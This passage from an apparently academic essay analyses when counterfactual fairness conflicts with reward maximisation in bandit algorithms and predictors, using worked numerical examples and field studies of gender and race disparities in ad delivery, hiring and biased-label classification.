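Averages can hide disparities in real records too. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the agency shortlisted women at only 79% of the men's rate. The agency's staff draw up the shortlists with the help of search software, so this is not a case of reward maximisation.

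### Whose reward it is

The third premise is more open to doubt than the arithmetic suggests. The test limits how much S affects the reward, which is whatever the decision-maker wants to maximise. In Gao and Feng's example, the reward is the site's revenue. The same gap in revenue between women and men could have different causes. If an algorithm earns little from women because it shows them adverts they have no use for, women have a complaint. If it earns little because it shows them cheaper products, many women would probably prefer it to an algorithm that earned as much from them as from men.

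The complaint is much clearer when the reward measures a benefit to the person. In *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020) imagine a system that recommends educational videos, where the reward is how much a student's performance improves. Alice and Bob are in the same school year and have the same grades. The system picks a video for each, and Alice's reward is 0.60 while Bob's is 0.80. Even if the system were fair to the videos, recommending those with male and female speakers equally often, Alice might still learn less than Bob.

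A large gap is evidence of unfairness only to the extent that the reward reflects something the person would want. Clicks measure this imperfectly. A click on a job advert probably means that the visitor found it useful, but a click on an advert for a high-interest loan may not.

### How the size of the groups matters

Let q be the share of visitors who are men. The averages for arms A and B are then

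μ_A = 0.90q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.40q

μ_B = 0.66q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 + 0.06q.

Arm A's lead in reward is 0.34q − 0.10. When q is above about 0.294, this lead is positive and equals the price of fairness.

| Share of men | Average under A | Average under B | Best arm | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.580 | 0.612 | B | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.660 | 0.624 | A | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.630 | A | 0.070 |
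| 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.654 | A | 0.206 |

Each arm has the same gap in every row, because the share of men does not affect what a given woman would have done as a man. Only the ranking by reward changes. A company could therefore use B in a market where a quarter of its customers are men and find no conflict between fairness and profit, then face a conflict when it enters a market where half of its customers are men.

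Switching from A to B reduces clicks by an average of 0.24 per man and increases them by 0.10 per woman. If q is the share of visitors who are men, the average loss per visitor is 0.24q − 0.10(1 − q). When 90% of visitors are men, their loss lowers the overall average by 0.216, while the women's gain raises it by only 0.01.

The incentive to keep an unfair arm is strongest when the disfavoured group is smallest. With q = 0.9, the women's click rate under A could fall from 0.50 to zero, and A would still average 0.81, compared with B's 0.654. If the groups were equal in size, A would lose its lead once the women's rate fell below 0.36. More generally, someone who maximises the average will accept a loss to each woman of up to q/(1 − q) times the gain to each man. That ratio is 1 for equal groups, 9 when women make up a tenth of visitors, and 99 when they make up a hundredth.

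Gao and Feng's remark about majority groups describes a likely case, but the best arm can also favour a minority. When 40% of visitors are men, A is still the best arm, although it serves the 60% who are women worse than B does. The men's larger gain per person makes up for their smaller number.

### When S affects every arm equally

Some difference between the groups is not enough to create the conflict. Write m_i(s) and m_i(s') for the expected rewards of the two groups under arm i, and suppose that S shifts every arm's reward by the same amount d:

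m_i(s) = m_i(s') + d for every arm i.

Every arm then has the same gap, g_i = |d|. If |d| is at most τ, every arm passes and the best arm is also the best fair arm. If |d| is greater than τ, every arm fails. The best arm can fail while another passes only if the size of the effect of S differs between arms. Statisticians call such a difference in effect an interaction, here between the arm and the sensitive attribute.

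An equal shift also means both groups have the same best arm, because adding d to every reward doesn't change the order of the arms. In the three-arm example, men do best under A and women under B, so the shift is not equal.

The conflict cannot occur without an interaction, but an interaction does not always cause it. For example, arms B and C have different gaps, but if the site could choose only between these two, the best arm would be B, which is fair.

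The equal-shift condition has to hold for the expected rewards themselves, and some ordinary effects of S violate it. Suppose that men click one and a half times as often as women under every ranking rule. Under one rule, the rates are 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, and under a much worse rule they are 0.12 and 0.08. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.04, so with τ = 0.10 the good rule fails and the bad one passes. When S multiplies rewards by the same factor for every arm, the gap is proportional to the reward, so the best arm always has the largest gap.

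Something similar happens with Chen and colleagues' logistic function, because it flattens out at low scores. If being a man adds 0.5 to the score under every arm, an arm with a click rate of 0.27 for women has a rate of 0.38 for men, a gap of 0.11. An arm with a rate of 0.05 for women has a gap of only 0.03. As long as all the rates stay below one half, the arm with the higher reward has the larger gap. Most adverts get clicks from far fewer than half of the people who see them, so the best arm could easily have the largest gap even if S acts on every arm's score in the same way.

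These cases make the second premise look quite safe. They also raise a question about the test, because a rule with click rates of 0.12 and 0.08 is not obviously fairer than one with rates of 0.60 and 0.40. A company that measured the ratio between the groups would judge the two rules equally fair.

### Hiding S from the policy

Stopping the policy from using S changes nothing in the three-arm example, because the site chose A without using S. A policy that cannot see S has to treat every visitor the same way. If it gives everyone A, men click at a rate of 0.90 and women at 0.50. The gap comes from how visitors respond to A, so it appears even if the site cannot tell men and women apart.

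Letting the policy use S can raise the average click rate and reduce the difference between men and women. If the site gives A to men and B to women, the click rates are 0.90 and 0.60, so the average is 0.75 and the difference is 0.30.

| Policy | Men | Women | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A for men, B for women | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

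The men do as well as before, and the women now get the arm that suits them better. This raises the average and narrows the difference.

However, the new policy still fails the test when τ is 0.10. Like the policy of giving men and women different drug doses, it is also unfair in its actions, and its gap depends on whether the arm changes with S. If the arm changes, the gap is 0.30. If the arm stays fixed, the gap is still 0.40 for every man and is 0.06 for every woman.

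Using S never lowers the highest reward a policy can reach, because the policy can ignore it, but it can widen the gap between the groups. When only 20% of visitors are men, the best policy without S gives everyone B, with an average reward of 0.612 and a gap of 0.06. With S, the best policy gives men A instead, which raises the average to 0.66 and the gap to 0.30. When the groups are equal in size, using S narrows the gap, because the site can stop giving women an arm that suits men. Whether a reward-maximiser becomes fairer when it learns people's sex therefore depends on the arms and on the mix of visitors.

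### Job adverts in the field

The example so far is invented, but field studies have found reward-seeking systems that produce disparities nobody asked for. In an older study, *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries, and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. They initially offered to pay up to $0.20 per click, then raised the limit to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where the advert reached too few people.

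Facebook showed the advert to over 20% more men than women. Men viewed it about 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, and among people aged 35 to 44, men had 45% more views. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131% for men, so lower interest among women does not seem to explain why a system that maximised clicks would favour men. Women also used Facebook more than men did, so they were not harder to reach.

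Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that adverts cost more to show to women. When someone loads a page, advertisers compete for the space in an automatic auction based on their bids and how likely the person is to click. Facebook recommended higher bids for reaching women. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to buy something, which suggests that shops had good reason to pay more to reach them. The careers advert had the same maximum bid for everyone, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. A system designed to get the cheapest clicks would then show the advert mostly to men without anyone intending it. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the code would not have helped regulators foresee this, because they would probably have found only an algorithm for keeping costs down.

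The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers could not see inside the auctions and did not assign the advert to people at random. They tested whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice by comparing countries where women had more or less access to education and work, and found no connection. But this test was fairly weak, partly because they had figures on women's participation in the labour market for only 80 of the countries and grouped the rest with the countries at or below the median.

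Men also saw the advert more often than women when the researchers repeated the exercise on other platforms. In 2017 slides of the same title, Lambrecht and Tucker report 38,000 views by men and 26,817 by women on Google, and 9,595 by men and 1,560 by women on Instagram. The causes may have differed. Women again clicked at a higher rate on Google, but men clicked about twice as often on Instagram, so Instagram's algorithm may have shown men the advert more because they clicked more.

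*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) comes closer to comparing two arms. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses. From April to November 2024, the agency ran two campaigns with identical settings, except that it told Google to maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other. Conversions were further clicks on useful links within the agency's website. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the views in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign.

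So changing the objective alone changed how much gender mattered, as the second premise claims. Corpus and Koenecke suggest that the way people responded may explain this. In the click campaign, men clicked at a higher rate than women, while in the conversion campaign women were slightly more likely to go on to the useful links. They could not confirm this explanation because Google does not reveal how its bidding works.

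All of these figures compare how many people in each group saw an advert, and do not measure what the same person would have seen with a different sex. The size of the disparity also varies a lot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical adverts on Meta's platforms, one with Meta's system for evening out delivery and one without it. They measured the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the audience the advert could have reached. Without the system, this share was above 10% for race in all 18 pairs, but below 5% for gender in 15 of the 18. The researchers expected several of the adverts to reach the groups unevenly, so the figures for race may well be higher than for a typical advert.

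Regulators have not accepted lack of intent as an excuse. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). In October, France's rights watchdog called Facebook's handling of job adverts indirect discrimination based on sex. Meta rejected that ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

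Advertisers can try to correct such a disparity by using S openly, with separate campaigns and budgets for men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook refused the adverts because US federal law bars aiming a job advert at only one gender. Corpus and Koenecke were able to do it for the small-business campaigns. In the click campaign, separate targeting cut the men's share of views from 55.0% to 52.2%, but each view cost more. In the conversion campaign, it overcorrected, raising the men's share from 48.6% to 52.6%.

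Imana and colleagues compared a similar split of the budget by group with Meta's own system. Meta's system brought the disparity by race below 10% in every pair, but the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. Splitting the budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. At least part of the extra cost to advertisers therefore came from the method Meta chose to reduce the disparity.

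## When fairness and reward agree

The price of fairness is zero exactly when at least one policy with the highest possible reward also meets the threshold. Such a policy is also the best fair policy. If no such policy exists, every fair policy has a reward below the maximum.

When two arms tie for the highest average reward, mixing them can be fair without reducing that reward, even if each arm alone is unfair. Suppose arm D gets clicks from 90% of men and 50% of women, while arm E gets clicks from 50% of men and 90% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, both arms average 0.70, and both fail the test at τ = 0.10. But a policy that chooses between them by coin toss is fair, because it gives everyone an expected reward of 0.70. If 60% of visitors are men, D averages 0.74 and E only 0.66, so fairness reduces the average reward. The best fair policy then uses D 62.5% of the time, which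 lowers the gap between men and women to 0.10 and the average to 0.71.

The reward lost by requiring fairness also depends on the threshold τ. As τ rises, the loss shrinks or stays the same, and it reaches zero when τ equals the smallest gap of any reward-maximising policy, which is 0.40 in the three-arm example. A claim about whether fairness reduces reward is therefore hard to interpret without a value of τ.

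### An arm that S does not affect

An arm always passes the counterfactual test if no causal path leads from S to the reward under that arm. Some arms block a path that exists under others. In the website model, S affects clicks through searches. The two groups average 4 and 2 clicks, or 3 overall if the groups are equal in size.

Suppose a second rule puts the same adverts on the home page for everyone, however much they search. Searches then don't affect clicks, so the gap is zero. If this rule averages 3.2 clicks, it is both fair and the best arm. If it averages 2.8, it is still fair, but a site that must choose one of the two rules loses 0.2 clicks per visitor whenever τ is below 2.

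So blocking the path makes an arm fair, but it gives no reason to expect that the arm earns the most. There is a more general reason why a very successful arm might be fair, which is that it leaves little room for a gap. Suppose the reward cannot exceed 1, an arm's average is μ, and the smaller group makes up a share m of the population. The difference between the groups' averages is then at most

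(1 − μ)/m.

A high average reward μ limits the gap between two groups, because the better-off group can average at most 1 and, in the worst case, the whole shortfall of 1 − μ falls on the smaller group. If a treatment works for 96% of patients and the groups are equal in size, the gap is at most 0.08. If the smaller group is a tenth of patients, the gap could be as large as 0.40. Most people ignore adverts, so the average reward there is too low for the limit to rule out a large gap.

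Accuracy and fairness also agree when predictions are perfect, because there are no errors to distribute unequally. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied US property taxes, which depend on officials' estimates of what each home would sell for. Most officials have sparse data, so their estimates tend towards the local average. Owners of cheap homes then pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. The researchers simulated better estimates using 26 million sales from 2,844 counties. Adding more features of each property made the estimates more accurate in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

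Fairness here means that owners of cheap homes do not pay a higher rate than owners of expensive ones, which is not a counterfactual test. The result shows that current estimates are poor enough to improve in both accuracy and fairness. It doesn't show that fairness never requires a loss of accuracy, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether the two would conflict among the best models. Similarly, adding a better arm to a bandit can raise both reward and fairness, even if the new best arm still fails the counterfactual test.

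### Fairness as merit

Merit-based fairness removes the conflict by definition. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, treat arms as groups of people, such as loan applicants, and call it unfair to favour an arm over another whose expected reward is at least as high. Write π_i for the probability that the learner chooses arm i in a given round. The learner is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of arms:

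π_i > π_j only if μ_i > μ_j.

The optimal policy satisfies this as long as it chooses equally good arms equally often, so merit-based fairness seems to cost nothing.

Joseph and colleagues show that this is true only for someone who already knows the arms' means. A learner cannot favour one arm until it has enough data to be confident that the arm is better. Their FairBandits algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm. If two intervals overlap, the arms might be equally good, so the algorithm chooses them equally often. Suppose the data so far give these intervals for three arms.

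| Arm | True mean | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

1. The intervals for arms 2 and 3 overlap, so π_2 = π_3.
2. The intervals for arms 1 and 2 overlap, so π_1 = π_2.
3. All three probabilities must therefore be 1/3, even though the data already show that arm 3 is better than arm 1.

Choosing at random earns an average of 0.65 per round, 0.15 less than arm 3 earns. An upper-confidence-bound learner would choose arm 3 immediately, but the fair learner has to keep choosing at random until the chain breaks. If the observed averages equal the true means, the chain breaks when the radius of the intervals falls from 0.10 to below 0.075, which takes about 78% more tries of every arm. FairBandits then drops arms 1 and 2 permanently.

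A fair learner loses much more reward on longer chains. In their proof, Joseph and colleagues spread the means of k arms between about one third and two thirds, so that neighbouring arms are either equal or differ by about 1/(3k). Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of k² tries of an arm. Until then, a fair learner has to choose all k arms equally often, so this takes on the order of k³ rounds. In each round, the learner earns about one half on average, while the best arm earns at least two thirds.

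Any learner that is fair in this sense needs about k³ rounds before its average loss starts to shrink, where k is the number of arms, while an ordinary learner needs only about k. With 100 arms, ignoring constants, the fair learner needs a million rounds and the ordinary one needs a hundred. Learners need just as many rounds under a weaker rule that only requires equal treatment of equally good arms.

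If the learner also has information about each applicant, the number of rounds a fair learner needs depends on how that information relates to the reward. When the expected reward is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of features. But suppose applicants repay a loan only if they meet every one of several conditions, such as having a degree and never having defaulted, and the learner has to discover which conditions matter. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair learner may then need exponentially many rounds, although the problem is easy without the fairness rule.

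All of these losses come from incomplete information, and they disappear once the learner has enough data. The conflict with counterfactual fairness remains even then. In the three-arm example, even if every click rate were known exactly, the site would lose reward for as long as it used the fair arm B instead of A.

Merit-based fairness also treats the reward as an accurate measure of merit. In *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022) consider an employer whose candidates come from several groups, some of which have lower rewards because of discrimination or a lack of money for training. They propose choosing the candidate whose rank within their own group is highest. If rewards have the same distribution in every group, this candidate also has the highest reward. Otherwise, fairness and reward maximisation often conflict.

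For example, suppose one candidate from each of two groups applies in every round. Rewards are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 in the first group, and between 0 and 0.5 in the second. Maximising reward means always hiring from the first group, which earns 0.75 on average. Hiring whoever ranks higher within their own group hires equally from both groups on average, and earns about 0.58. So hiring on merit maximises reward by definition only if merit is measured on the same scale for everyone, and people often disagree about whether that is fair.

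### When the recorded reward is biased

The reward in the data may also be wrong. If whoever records it underrates one group, a fairness constraint can lower the recorded reward and raise the true one.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this can happen in classification, where the reward is accuracy. These figures are invented but fit their model. A quarter of the applicants for a job belong to a disadvantaged group. Half of the applicants in each group look qualified on paper, and 80% of those who look qualified are qualified, as are 20% of the rest. Past assessors recorded 40% of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified, and made no such mistakes about anyone else.

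Among members of the disadvantaged group who look qualified, the records therefore show only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% as qualified. This is less than half, so a learner that maximises accuracy on the records rejects the whole group.

| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone in the disadvantaged group | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Accept everyone who looks qualified | 77.0% | 80.0% |

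Under an equal opportunity constraint, people recorded as qualified must have the same chance of acceptance in each group. The learner can then reject the whole disadvantaged group only by rejecting everyone, which would cut its recorded accuracy to 55%, so it accepts everyone who looks qualified instead. The constraint lowers recorded accuracy by half a percentage point but raises true accuracy by 7.5 points.

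Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, η the chance that appearances mislead, and ν the chance that assessors overlook a qualified member of that group. When mislabelling is the only bias, the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Among the applicants who look qualified, accepting everyone instead of rejecting everyone raises recorded accuracy by 0.44, the sum of 0.45 from the advantaged group and −0.01 from the disadvantaged group. The constraint ties the two groups together, so the advantaged group's good records outweigh the disadvantaged group's bad ones. According to Blum and Stangl, the constraint works when r is at most a quarter, η is below a third, data is unlimited and both groups have the same proportion of truly qualified people. Under these conditions, it works however often assessors overlook qualified people, unless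 they always do.

The best rule must also satisfy the fairness constraint on the biased records. It satisfies equal opportunity, because the assessors overlook qualified people at the same rate whether or not they look qualified. In both groups, 80% of the people recorded as qualified look qualified. Equalised odds, a stricter constraint, also requires people recorded as unqualified to have the same chance of acceptance in each group. In the disadvantaged group, many of these people are really qualified, so 37% of those recorded as unqualified look qualified, compared with 20% in the advantaged group. The best rule therefore fails equalised odds on these records. Demographic parity fails when the data leave out some qualified members of the disadvantaged group, because equal acceptance rates in the data are then not equal rates in the population.

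*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the positive result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier on the true data is fair and robust. Under these conditions, fairness does not reduce accuracy on the true data, and the constraint can recover that classifier from biased records.

Biased records can make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated biased labels on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Among the classifiers they tested, the fairer ones were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the unbiased labels. The simulation assumes that the true labels are independent of the protected attribute, which makes this result likely. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can appear circular,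 but reply that it isn't quite, since a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. They add that their conclusions do not apply where the assumption is false.

A counterfactual gap in reward is more vulnerable to biased measurement of the reward than equal opportunity is, because the bias changes the gap directly. Suppose an employer assigns trainees, half of them men and half women, to one of three courses, and the reward is 1 if the trainee later does the job well. Managers notice all of the men's successes but only half of the women's.

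| Course | Men | Women, true | Women, recorded | True average | Recorded average | True gap | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.555 | 0.415 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Without a fairness constraint, the employer chooses course 1, which has the highest recorded average. With τ = 0.30, course 1 fails and the employer chooses course 2, which has the highest true average and is almost perfectly fair. Tightening the threshold to τ = 0.10 makes the result less fair. Course 2 now fails too because of its recorded gap, so the employer is left with course 3, which is worse than course 1 on average and treats men much worse than women.

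If the employer knew that managers miss half of the women's successes, it could solve the problem by doubling the recorded figures for women. But such corrections need the right model of the bias, and two biases can mask each other. Blum and Stangl describe a group in which a quarter of people are qualified. Suppose it has 400 people, 100 of them qualified. If assessors overlook half of the qualified people, and two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, the records show 50 qualified people out of 200. That is still a quarter, so a correction based on overall proportions would miss both biases.

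### When fair predictions cost no accuracy

Research on prediction gives more exact conditions under which fairness requires no loss of reward. The reward is again accuracy, and the counterfactual test applies to the prediction itself, so the test is closer to fairness of action than to fairness of outcome.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, find the most accurate predictor that is perfectly fair. It averages the best prediction for the person as they are and the best prediction for them with the other value of S, weighting each by the share of the population with that value of S. Silva's reply about the law school applicants used this kind of average.

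Let q be the share of people with S = s, and let m(u, s) be the expected outcome for someone with noise u and that value of S. The fair predictor's extra squared error is

q(1 − q) · E[(m(U, s) − m(U, s'))²].

Suppose everyone would get a grade of 70 as a man and 60 as a woman, and the groups are equal in size. The fair prediction is 65 for everybody, which is wrong by 5 in every case and adds 25 to the average squared error. If 90% of people are men, the fair prediction is 69, and it adds 9. That prediction is wrong by 1 for each man and by 9 for each woman, so the average error can be small even when the errors for a minority are large.

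The formula gives zero only if S makes no difference to anyone's expected outcome. This is the "no path" condition again, except that effects may also cancel exactly. The formula assumes that S is independent of the noise and that a person's features together with S determine their noise exactly. The researchers can then work out what each person's features would have been with the other value of S. If they have to estimate those features, the predictor is no longer perfectly fair. Zhou and colleagues show that the unfairness is at most the estimation error times the predictor's sensitivity to it. If one more search changes a prediction by at most 0.02, and the estimates are wrong by up to 3 searches, the unfairness is at most 0.06.

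The most recent result relaxes the second assumption. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) considers students whose ability can be worked out from their coursework and sex, while chance events, such as a neighbour distracting a student from homework, remain unknown. In the counterfactual world, ability stays the same but the chance events are drawn again. Counterfactual fairness is then demographic parity among people of equal ability, which is stricter than the overall parity at issue in Silva's dispute with Rosenblatt and Witter.

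The best fair predictor ranks each student's predicted grade among students of the same sex and ability, then averages the grades at that rank in each group. If a woman is at the 80th percentile, and the grades at that percentile are 66 for women and 72 for men of her ability, her fair prediction is 69 when the groups are equal in size. The fair predictor's extra error is at most the unfairness of the best unconstrained predictor, measured by how far apart the groups' predictions are. Requiring fairness therefore adds no error if the best unconstrained predictor is already fair, and little if it is nearly fair. Learning the fair predictor from n students adds an error that shrinks roughly with the cube root of n, so halving that error takes about eight times as much data. Generali Lince and colleagues make the strong assumption that the function linking coursework and sex to ability is known.

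These results measure accuracy on data like those used for training. If the data are biased, accuracy elsewhere may matter more. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask when the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in an unbiased population. They prove that it is in two cases where selection into the data creates the association between S and the outcome:

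- People enter the data depending on their group and the outcome itself, for example if people with a disease are more likely to have a laboratory test and so are richer people. The outcome must also be as common in the data as in the unbiased population.
- People enter the data depending on their group and the features used for prediction, for example if a bank has records only of its own customers.

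Both cases require the association to be purely spurious, meaning S has no effect on the outcome. The guarantee does not hold if the outcome itself is mismeasured, as when the police record more of one group's crimes. Anthis and Veitch tried all three cases on census income data with a simulated protected attribute.

| Source of bias | Ordinary predictor, biased data | Fair predictor, biased data | Ordinary predictor, unbiased data | Fair predictor, unbiased data |
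|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the features | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Mismeasured outcome | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |

The fair predictor was more accurate on unbiased data in two cases and equally accurate in the third. The largest gain came when the outcome was mismeasured, which is the case without a guarantee. The gains are small, and the researchers created the biases themselves, so the table illustrates the argument but doesn't show how often real data are like this.

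Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, go further and judge accuracy in an imaginary fair world where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Fairness and accuracy agree there almost by definition. They transform real data to approximate such a world, and in tests on simulated data and US mortgage records, enforcing fairness on the transformed data did not reduce accuracy. They justify the approach by assuming that differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Even if that is true, the approach does not help a decision-maker whose rewards come from the actual world, such as a lender, who cannot collect the repayments that borrowers would have made if their parents had not faced discrimination.

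The conflict returns when predictions are judged by their accuracy in the actual world. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) concludes from several datasets that causal fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension". With US census data on salaries, removing the direct, indirect or spurious effect of sex never made the predictions more accurate. Removing the direct effect gave the best trade-off, greatly reducing the difference between men and women for a small loss of accuracy. The paper also explains why other researchers often find no conflict. Many of their studies use criteria such as equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always meets, so good predictors lose little accuracy by meeting them. But a perfect predictor does not meet counterfactual fairness if S affects the outcome.

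The accuracy lost to fairness also depends on how strict the fairness rule is. In a version of their linear example, S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, W = S + U_W, where U_W has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is S + W plus unpredictable noise. Changing S from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 2, half directly and half through W. The predictor 1 + (W − S) is counterfactually fair because W − S equals the noise U_W, and its extra squared error is 1. In this predictor, a negative direct effect of S cancels a positive indirect effect through W. If the rule requires each effect to be zero separately, a linear predictor can use neither S nor W, and the extra error rises to 2.

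### How to check

With τ = 0, fairness and reward agree only if the best policy treats both values of S exactly alike, which would usually be a coincidence unless there is a structural reason for it. A looser threshold makes agreement much more likely. The most direct check is to estimate the best arm's gap, whatever the reason for its size. Where the group-level gap equals the difference between the groups' average rewards, modest random samples are enough. With click rates near one half, about 770 visitors from each group give the difference to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If τ = 0.10, a measured gap of 0.03 would suggest that the true gap is within the threshold, but a measured gap of 0.08 would leave this uncertain. This check can miss individual gaps that cancel out across a group.

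Another check, suggested by how Leininger and colleagues test their transformed data, is to tighten the fairness constraint step by step and see whether the reward falls. If it stays level down to the chosen τ, meeting the constraint involves no loss of reward among the available policies, at least as measured by the recorded reward.

One can check whether an arm blocks every path from S by listing the features that S influences and varying them one at a time to see whether the reward changes. This is easy for a rule that ignores searches but difficult for one that uses hundreds of features. If fairness means merit, the main question is whether rewards are comparable between groups. The answer matters only if the groups' reward distributions differ, because otherwise ranking within groups and ranking overall give the same choices.

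Detecting biased rewards requires evidence from outside the records. The employer in the training example could ask reviewers who do not know each trainee's sex to reassess a random sample of recorded failures. After course 2, they would find that 28 of every 72 women recorded as failures had done well, but none of the men recorded as failures had. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that trained models on data with different kinds of bias. Mislabelling people in the disadvantaged group affected fairness much more than including too few of them, so this check deserves priority.

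When prediction errors come from a known kind of bias, Anthis and Veitch offer a test that needs no counterfactual data. In their causal models, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity when the outcome is mismeasured, to equalised odds when people's inclusion in the data depends on the outcome, and to calibration when it depends on the features. Calibration means that a given prediction is equally reliable for each group. A practitioner can measure any of these, but must know which kind of bias is present to choose the right one. The test also requires that S has no effect on the true outcome. This is even harder to check, because the two are associated in the biased data whether or not there is an effect.

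## What a fair choice gives up, and whether that counts against it

In the three-arm example, the site loses nearly as many clicks by moving from A to B as it does by then moving from B to C to reach exact equality, but different people bear the losses in each move.

| Change | Men | Women | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | −0.24 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| From B to C | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

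Suppose a click means the visitor found something useful, so a higher click rate is a benefit. Moving from A to B then makes men worse off and women better off. Moving from B to C makes both groups worse off, and closes the gap only because men lose more than women do.

Plečko and Bareinboim compare fairness constraints by dividing the reduction in disparity by the loss that comes with it. By that measure, moving from A to B narrows the gap by 4.9 points for each point of reward lost, and moving from B to C narrows it by only 0.75.

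A site that chooses at random between two arms can also reach the gaps in between. As τ falls from 0.40 to 0.06, the best fair policy shifts gradually from A to B, and men lose 2.4 clicks for every click that women gain. Below 0.06 it mixes B with C, and any further tightening hurts everyone. (At τ = 0.10 the best mixture still uses A for about 12% of visitors, but single arms are enough for the arguments that follow.)

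### When every stakeholder prefers another policy

One option Pareto dominates another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If the parties are men and women, B dominates C, while neither A nor B dominates the other.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that several causal fairness rules almost always lead to dominated policies. Their parties are stakeholders with different views about what a policy should achieve, rather than the people it affects. In their main example, a college can admit a fixed share b of its applicants, and its policy sets each applicant's chance of admission from their race and test score. A stakeholder's value for admitting someone with features x is

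u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · [1 if x belongs to the under-represented group, otherwise 0].

Stakeholders differ only in λ, the weight (zero or more) they give to diversity. The theorem also covers wider families of stakeholders, as long as the members agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is one alternative within the budget that every member of the family prefers to it.

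Under these assumptions, an undominated policy must set a threshold for each race and admit the applicants above it. If it rejected one applicant and admitted a less promising applicant of the same race, every stakeholder would prefer to swap the two.

The theorem covers three kinds of rule:

- Counterfactual equalised odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each race, and it does the same among those who would not graduate.
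- Conditional principal fairness: the shares are equal among applicants who are alike both in whether they would graduate if admitted and in whether they would graduate if rejected. The rule may also require them to share other features.
- Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, applied to each applicant's chance of admission.

For almost every population, any policy that meets one of these rules exactly is strongly dominated. Counterfactual equalised odds with two races illustrates why. An undominated policy consists of two thresholds, one for each race. The budget and the requirement to treat those who would graduate equally are generally enough to fix both thresholds. The rule also requires equal treatment of those who would not graduate, which these thresholds can satisfy only by coincidence. Even then, a few more such applicants just above one threshold would make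 their treatment unequal.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. With finitely many types of applicant, a population is a list of proportions, and a list drawn at random from any probability density has zero probability of being an exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalisation of this idea for infinitely many types. "Almost every" describes the space of possible populations, so it does not rule out real populations that are exceptions for some structural reason.

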